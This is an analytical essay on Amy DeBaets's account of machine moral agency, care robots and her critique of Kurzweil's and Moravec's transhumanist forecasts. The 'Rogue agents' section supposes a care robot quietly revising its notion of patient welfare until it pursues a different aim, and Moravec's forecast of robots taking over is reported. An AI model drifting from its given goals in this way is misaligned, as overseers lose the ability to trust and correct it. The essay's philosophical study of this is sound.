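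There is often other evidence. Fortune (2025) reports that Robin, a robot that gives emotional support in 30 US health facilities, acts like a little girl because its makers programmed it to. Anyone who knows this has little reason to infer from its behaviour that it has a little girl's feelings.

DeBaets's position looks better if we distinguish, as Semler does, between cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling it too. DeBaets mostly describes the cognitive kind, and behaviour is decent evidence for that, since a machine that misreads people will sooner or later do the wrong thing. Semler argues that cognitive empathy is enough for moral agency. Psychopaths tend to have plenty of it and little affective empathy, and Semler suggests that they may be moral agents who behave badly. Con artists also need to read people well, so cognitive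 empathy doesn't make anyone kind, and DeBaets needs teleology for that.

This creates a problem for the endnote on developmental disabilities, which include autism. According to research that Semler cites, autistic people tend to have high affective but low cognitive empathy, so a strict test could exclude some of the people DeBaets counts as moral agents. The test should presumably be lenient, since DeBaets asks only for a rudimentary theory of mind.

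Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, relies even more heavily on behaviour. If someone breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he would rather watch a match, the friend's resentment hurts and may make him more reliable, but it doesn't directly make him care about the moral reason for keeping promises. People hold one another responsible on this basis, so Gogoshin argues that a robot that reliably obeyed moral rules would be responsible too. DeBaets would probably say that such a robot could still be a mere rule-follower. Gogoshin reserves "moral autonomy" for something more demanding, and doesn't think it is a realistic goal for robots.

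### Rogue agents

DeBaets praises learning that rewrites an agent's rules, but later worries that a machine able to change its underlying goals might stop being a moral agent and become a dangerous "rogue" agent. DeBaets therefore wants the machine to keep some of its original goals.

In practice, this would mean letting the machine revise its rules while its aim stays fixed. A care robot might learn that its rule of giving every patient bad news immediately does harm, and change the rule while still aiming at the patient's welfare. But it could also gradually revise what it counts as welfare, until it was pursuing a different aim under the same name. DeBaets leaves the content of the good open, so her essay gives no basis for deciding what designers should make permanent. If they made a mistaken idea of welfare permanent, the robot couldn't correct it by learning.

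By DeBaets's definitions, a rogue agent in this sense has lost its orientation toward the good altogether. It would be amoral but still able to plan. A wicked agent, by contrast, is immoral and therefore still a moral agent.

*Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* doesn't settle who would be to blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, raises the question of whether a machine that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible. Sison and Redín would still blame the people behind the machine. If DeBaets is right that the original aim must survive, designers are at least responsible for how well they protected it.

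### A care robot and a software agent

DeBaets cited Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the sociable robot Kismet as examples of what machines could do. Care robots can now do practical work on a ward. The Hangzhou reporter 徐 (2026), in *山东小伙把家安在西湖大学对面 造了一个“机器人护士” 能帮护士做什么？*, describes Xiaobei, a wheeled robot due to start at a hospital there in the second half of 2026 at the earliest. In a test, an elderly man in bed asked it to take his blood pressure. It told him where to put his arm, held out the monitor, read him the result and sent it to the nurses' station. At night, when one or two nurses may be looking after more than 20 rooms, it makes rounds by itself and alerts them if a bed is empty.

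Xiaobei clearly has embodiment. It can work out whether a half-open door leaves it enough room, but learning in DeBaets's sense would require it to change how it makes decisions after a mistake. It shows little empathy, since it can detect an empty bed without any idea of why the patient left. Its designers built it for the patients' good, but that doesn't show that the robot wants anything. If a patient asked it not to report that he had gone to sit with his dying wife, a moral agent would weigh his privacy against the risk of a fall, and might offer to go with him. A robot that could only send the alert might be very useful, but it wouldn't be a moral agent.

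In June 2026, an operator was controlling Alter-Ego, a humanoid robot on trial in a Milan hospital. eNCA's *Meet Alter-Ego* reported that it would work autonomously from July. While a human makes the robot's decisions, the human is the agent and the robot is in effect a remote extension of the human's body. Once the robot runs on its own software, one can ask whether it is an agent itself.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions medicine, finance and science as fields in which software agents act. An agent with no robot attached might read patients' records, reorder the nurses' rounds and send instructions to the pumps that deliver drugs. It would probably meet DeBaets's embodiment condition, because she allows remote and distributed bodies. The same program would fail it in a sealed simulation with invented patients. The condition therefore excludes very little, because most useful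 software affects someone. It also has little to do with the body in the dissertation, which mattered partly because it could suffer.

The software agent may do better than Xiaobei on learning and empathy. It can change its plan after a nurse corrects it, although lasting changes to the underlying model usually require retraining. It can also often infer from a message that someone is frightened, which is at least evidence of cognitive empathy.

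Teleology is more doubtful. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a stable one of their own. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that they make no commitments and that the randomness in how they produce text isn't choice. Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but an agent whose output is partly random can still have a steady aim. The better test is whether the agent keeps protecting patients when someone rephrases the request or gives it a reason to stop.

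DeBaets thought empathy might be the hardest condition to meet and teleology was mainly a matter of design. The reverse seems closer to the truth for language models, because they are already fairly good at working out what people feel, but it is much harder to tell what, if anything, they consistently want.

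## Criticism of transhumanism and the singularity

DeBaets first criticized transhumanism in two dissertation chapters on "robotic futurism", a term DeBaets uses for popular and technical writing that predicts what robots and AI will become. DeBaets counts Brooks and Breazeal as futurists too but mostly approves of them, and mainly criticizes the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

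### What Kurzweil and Moravec predicted

Kurzweil predicts that the singularity will arrive in 2045 and complete a merger of humans with their technology. He expects people to replace most of their organs with more durable parts and eventually to copy their minds into computers, which futurists call uploading. They could then live as long as they liked. He also expects disease and poverty to end, because the necessary technology would become almost free. According to DeBaets, Kurzweil was taking more than 200 supplements a day in the hope of living to see the singularity.

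Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in 1999 that robots would reach human-level intelligence by 2040 and far surpass it within another ten years. He expected these robots, which he called humanity's "mind children", to do all the work, leaving humans to live like the idle rich for a while, and then to take over as the human race faded away. A few people might survive as uploads. A machine would strip away the brain layer by layer, reproducing each layer in a computer, until the person woke up in a new body.

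DeBaets finds six faults in this kind of writing: mind-body dualism, the hope of immortality through uploading, a mistaken theory of evolution, a determinism that discourages political action, faith in technology to solve social problems, and privilege that the writers don't notice.

### The mind as a pattern

Kurzweil and Moravec think a person is a pattern of information that happens to run on a brain. Moravec argues that the atoms in a body change over a lifetime while the person remains, so the person must be the pattern, and "the rest is mere jelly". DeBaets calls this a materialist dualism because it does not appeal to an immaterial soul but still separates the real person from a disposable body.

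DeBaets traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information, which measures a message in bits whether it is on paper or in a circuit. But a person may not be much like a message. DeBaets draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that human concepts come from having a particular kind of body. For example, people talk about prices rising, probably because they have seen piles get taller when added to. DeBaets also thinks that forgetting the body makes it easier to ignore people whose bodies affect how others treat them, especially women and minorities.

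All this shows that bodies shape minds, but not that a mind couldn't survive a change of body. Uploading needn't mean having no body, since Moravec promised a new one. The objection is also harder for DeBaets to make, because they allow that a mind might emerge in a machine. Moravec does have a problem in showing that an upload would be the same person as the original. A computer could run the same pattern twice, and two people who go on to live separate lives can't both be the person who was copied.

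*Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism*, published in *Christian Bioethics* in 2025, raises a different objection. On this view, every person overlaps with a living animal made of organic parts, so replacing those parts with inorganic ones could kill the animal. The surgeon couldn't call the death an unintended side effect, because the rebuilding works by taking the animal apart. DeBaets would have trouble using this argument while also holding that a person's body needn't be carbon-based.

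DeBaets doubts that mind uploading will ever work, but their main objections concern the effort people would spend on it and who would benefit. In a 2009 chapter on radical life extension, DeBaets and Nigel Cameron argued that the treatments would spread slowly beyond the rich, and not very far. DeBaets's dissertation adds the prospect of a "tyranny of the baby boomers", in which judges, executives and professors never give up their jobs. Kurzweil answers that prices would fall too quickly for unequal access to matter. Prices did fall that way for mobile phones, but much less for hospital care, which takes up a lot of skilled people's time. Some of DeBaets's worries fit life extension better than uploading. For example, DeBaets lists urban sprawl among the drawbacks of both, although uploaded people wouldn't need houses.

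DeBaets also repeats Brooks's story about Pattie Maes, a researcher who compared futurists' predicted dates for uploading with their ages. Each futurist expected uploading to arrive when they were about 70. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, but it provides little evidence about whether uploading is possible.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his confidence about timing on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at a similar cost. Over 45 years, that makes 22 or 23 doublings, an increase of several million times. Kurzweil extends the trend to all technology, and back through the evolution of life. He argues that evolution builds on the order it has already produced and draws new variety from the surrounding chaos, so order grows exponentially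 and valuable results arrive faster and faster.

Kurzweil's conclusion doesn't follow, because a process can build on its earlier results and still grow slowly. It grows exponentially only if each increase stays proportional to what is already there, and Kurzweil needs a separate reason to expect that. DeBaets points out that a species in a new habitat may multiply exponentially for a time, but then it runs short of food or meets predators. Kurzweil replies that order and chaos are unlimited resources, which is much the same as assuming the conclusion.

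DeBaets's main objection is that evolution has no direction. They cite the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who accepted that the most complex organism alive has tended to become more complex over time, but denied that life as a whole was moving that way. Bacteria have remained the most common form of life for billions of years. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms survive in a particular environment, and intelligence often isn't one of them.

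DeBaets seems right about the biology, but the singularity doesn't depend on it. J. Storrs Hall expected a sufficiently advanced AI to improve itself faster than humans could. That claim is about engineering and could be true even if evolution has no goal. To answer it, a critic would need to show that improvements become harder to find at least as quickly as the machines get better at finding them.

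DeBaets's example in the introduction is a better warning against extrapolating from computing power. In 2000, Moravec predicted that by 2010 robots would clean people's houses, including vacuuming and dusting. At the rate of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip would have grown about 32-fold in those ten years. By 2012, DeBaets had a robot that vacuumed, but robots still could not dust. Dusting is harder because a robot has to reach shelves and pick up ornaments without breaking them, whereas vacuuming only requires it to move around a flat floor.

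DeBaets says Moravec assumed that cleaning was one fairly simple set of tasks. This is odd, because Moravec had observed in 1988 that it is easier to get a computer to do well on an adult intelligence test than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

### Politics and privilege

DeBaets accuses Kurzweil, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky of encouraging the attitude that the future is inevitable, so there is little point in arguing about which technologies to fund or restrict. But Minsky's view differs from the other two men's. Kurzweil thinks history has a destination whatever anyone does, while Minsky held only that physical laws and chance settle every human choice. Those choices still affect what happens next, so his view gives people no reason not to vote. Minsky himself urged people to avoid a "world-wrecking mistake",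 and DeBaets admits in a footnote to being unsure how this fits with his determinism.

DeBaets gives a more practical reply to the claim that technology will end poverty. Someone has to pay for a useful technology, patent owners mustn't block one another, and the product has to reach people who can't afford it. Kurzweil mostly skips these steps. However, DeBaets overstates the opposite case by claiming that most people's incomes, and not only in the United States, had fallen over the past generation. Incomes in China and India had risen sharply, and the share of the world's population in extreme poverty more than halved between 1990 and 2012. Economic policy contributed greatly to these gains, so they still support the view that technology doesn't reduce poverty by itself.

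DeBaets charges futurists with privilege because most are older, well-off white men who assume that they will be among the winners. Her most telling evidence is Kurzweil's list of organs that people will be able to do without, which includes the heart, the lungs and most of the digestive system. He thinks people may want to keep the skin, which he says includes "our primary and secondary sex organs". DeBaets observes that this describes a man's body and not a woman's.

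DeBaets's case against Moravec is less fair. Moravec wrote that humans could probably arrange "a comfortable retirement" before fading away, and DeBaets takes him to mean people like himself. DeBaets also says he never considered the suffering his revolution could cause. But DeBaets reports in another footnote that Moravec expected billions of displaced workers to fall into poverty and then vote for a share of the wealth. So he had considered the suffering, though he may have been far too optimistic about how that would go.

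### Later writings on transhumanism

DeBaets returned to these themes in "Rapture of the Geeks: Singularitarianism, Feminism, and the Yearning for Transcendence". It appeared in *Religion and Transhumanism* (2014), in a section on eschatology, the theology of the end of the world and what people may hope for. Singularitarians look forward to the singularity and want to help bring it about. Many evangelicals believe that in the rapture Christ will take living believers up to heaven. DeBaets had already described Kurzweil in similar terms, as hoping to live long enough for history to sweep him up into immortality.

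The feminism in the title presumably continues the argument about forgotten bodies. The dissertation treats the wish to reach beyond one's limits as part of being a person, so "yearning for transcendence" is probably not an insult. DeBaets objects to the expectation that technology will abolish those limits. The comparison with religion may explain why people want to believe in the singularity, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

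The title of another DeBaets essay, "Enhancement for All?", raises the question of who would get the technology. The same question is central to *Christianity and Transhumanism in the Inequity Era* (2025), which is probably also by DeBaets, although a theological library catalogue lists the author as "Amy Debates", apparently a misspelling. According to the abstract, technologies for the human body aren't neutral, and people should judge them by their effect on the least privileged in global society. This adds a practical test to DeBaets's earlier criticisms. A cheap vaccine that reached poor countries could easily pass, while a life-extending treatment for billionaires would not.

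The author considers how Christian communities responded to the COVID pandemic and writes partly as a healthcare worker. If the author is DeBaets, this is a rare clue to their work after Oakland, though the abstract doesn't specify the job. The article appeared in the same issue of *Christian Bioethics* as the argument about killing the human animal. The issue's overview, *Christianity, Technology, and Culture in the Age of the Posthuman* (2025), reports that several contributors accept some forms of enhancement, but all think the philosophy behind transhumanism threatens to distort Christian ideas of human nature, hope and justice.

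### Religious and feminist cases for enhancement

Other writers think religion and transhumanism can be compatible. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, argues that parts of transhumanism fit some version of every major faith. He was then editor of the journal that later published DeBaets's essay on moral agents. He cites surveys of more than 1,100 members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 24% described themselves as religious or spiritual and 62% as secular. He also draws on the theologian Ted Peters, who rejects the popular idea of the soul as a separate spiritual substance. Hughes reasons that if a soul emerges from a brain, it might also emerge from a machine.

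DeBaets does not object to that, since they don't believe in a separate soul either. More recently, Peters (2024) asked in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* whether Christians could use enhancement to enrich the soul and improve society.

Hughes says it is a caricature to suggest that transhumanists care only about reason, and names Kurzweil among those who have thought seriously about embodiment. Kurzweil is a strange choice given the list of organs, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom is a better one. Bostrom's statement of transhumanist values makes wide access to the technology a basic condition, and DeBaets uses his work on threats to human survival against Kurzweil. The six faults therefore apply to particular futurists much more than to transhumanism in general. DeBaets could still point out that none of the ten statements the association's members most agreed on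 is about fair access.

In *Feminism and Enhancement*, Veit and Browning (2024) address the political objection. They define an enhancement as anything expected to improve a person's wellbeing, judged by that person's own goals. One of their examples is endometriosis, a painful disease in which cells like those lining the uterus grow elsewhere in the body. Doctors often take years to diagnose it, partly because they discount women's pain. The disease is partly heritable, so gene editing might one day prevent it. Veit and Browning would support this as long as women remained free to conceive naturally and nobody pressured them into using gene editing.

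Veit and Browning are more cautious about drugs such as modafinil, which keeps people awake. A woman who does most of the housework might use it to keep up with her male colleagues. It could help her, but she would still do most of the housework, and her employer might come to expect the extra hours. Veit and Browning think women can use such drugs while campaigning for a fairer arrangement. This seems reasonable for someone who needs help now, although an employer who gets the extra hours has less reason to change anything.

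Veit and Browning's definition makes enhancement easier to defend, because it covers ordinary medicine and excludes anything that people don't expect to benefit from. DeBaets says there is nothing wrong with wanting a long and healthy life, and would probably welcome a way to prevent endometriosis. They disagree mainly about who would get such treatments. Veit and Browning want disadvantaged groups to have priority, while DeBaets expects the rich to get there first. Their proposal is compatible with her prediction, but it needs a health system willing to carry it out.

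### The forecasts in 2026

In 2012 DeBaets complained that robotics and AI had long suffered from unrealistic expectations of what was "just around the corner". DeBaets also imagined a morning in September 2025 with Colleen, a humanoid household robot. Colleen cooks an omelette, drives her owner to work, walks downstairs to fetch tea and goes home to clean the kitchen. She is full of information but has few insights into the article her owner is writing. DeBaets used the scene to ask whether Colleen was a person, not to make a forecast, but its date makes it natural to compare Colleen with the real robots of 2025.

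By September 2025, the situation was almost the reverse. A chatbot could discuss the article, often usefully, but nobody could buy a robot that did Colleen's housework. Some cities had driverless taxis, but these didn't use humanoid robots as drivers. Even in June 2026, the humanoid robot being tested in the Milan hospital had a human operator. DeBaets's complaint has held up well for household robots, and so has their explanation that the skills of a two-year-old are among the hardest to build.

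The complaint is out of date for AI software, which now proves theorems that specialists had failed to prove and does long programming tasks by itself. Hall thought that AI somewhat more capable than the best individual humans would appear in the 2020s if someone found a general way for machines to learn on their own, and that was a good forecast, at least in mathematics.

DeBaets also wrote that an AI without experience of the physical world could process vast amounts of information but could not be even "concretely intelligent". This now looks too strong, because language models learned mostly from text and are useful for many practical problems, although they would still need a capable body to tidy a room. DeBaets reports that Brooks considered and dismissed the idea that lifelike machines were disappointing because computers weren't powerful enough. He may have been right about lifelike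 robots, but a large part of the progress in software has come from more computing power.

It is too early to judge the boldest predictions. Moravec's date for human-level robots is 14 years away, Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 19 years away, and nobody has yet uploaded a human mind.
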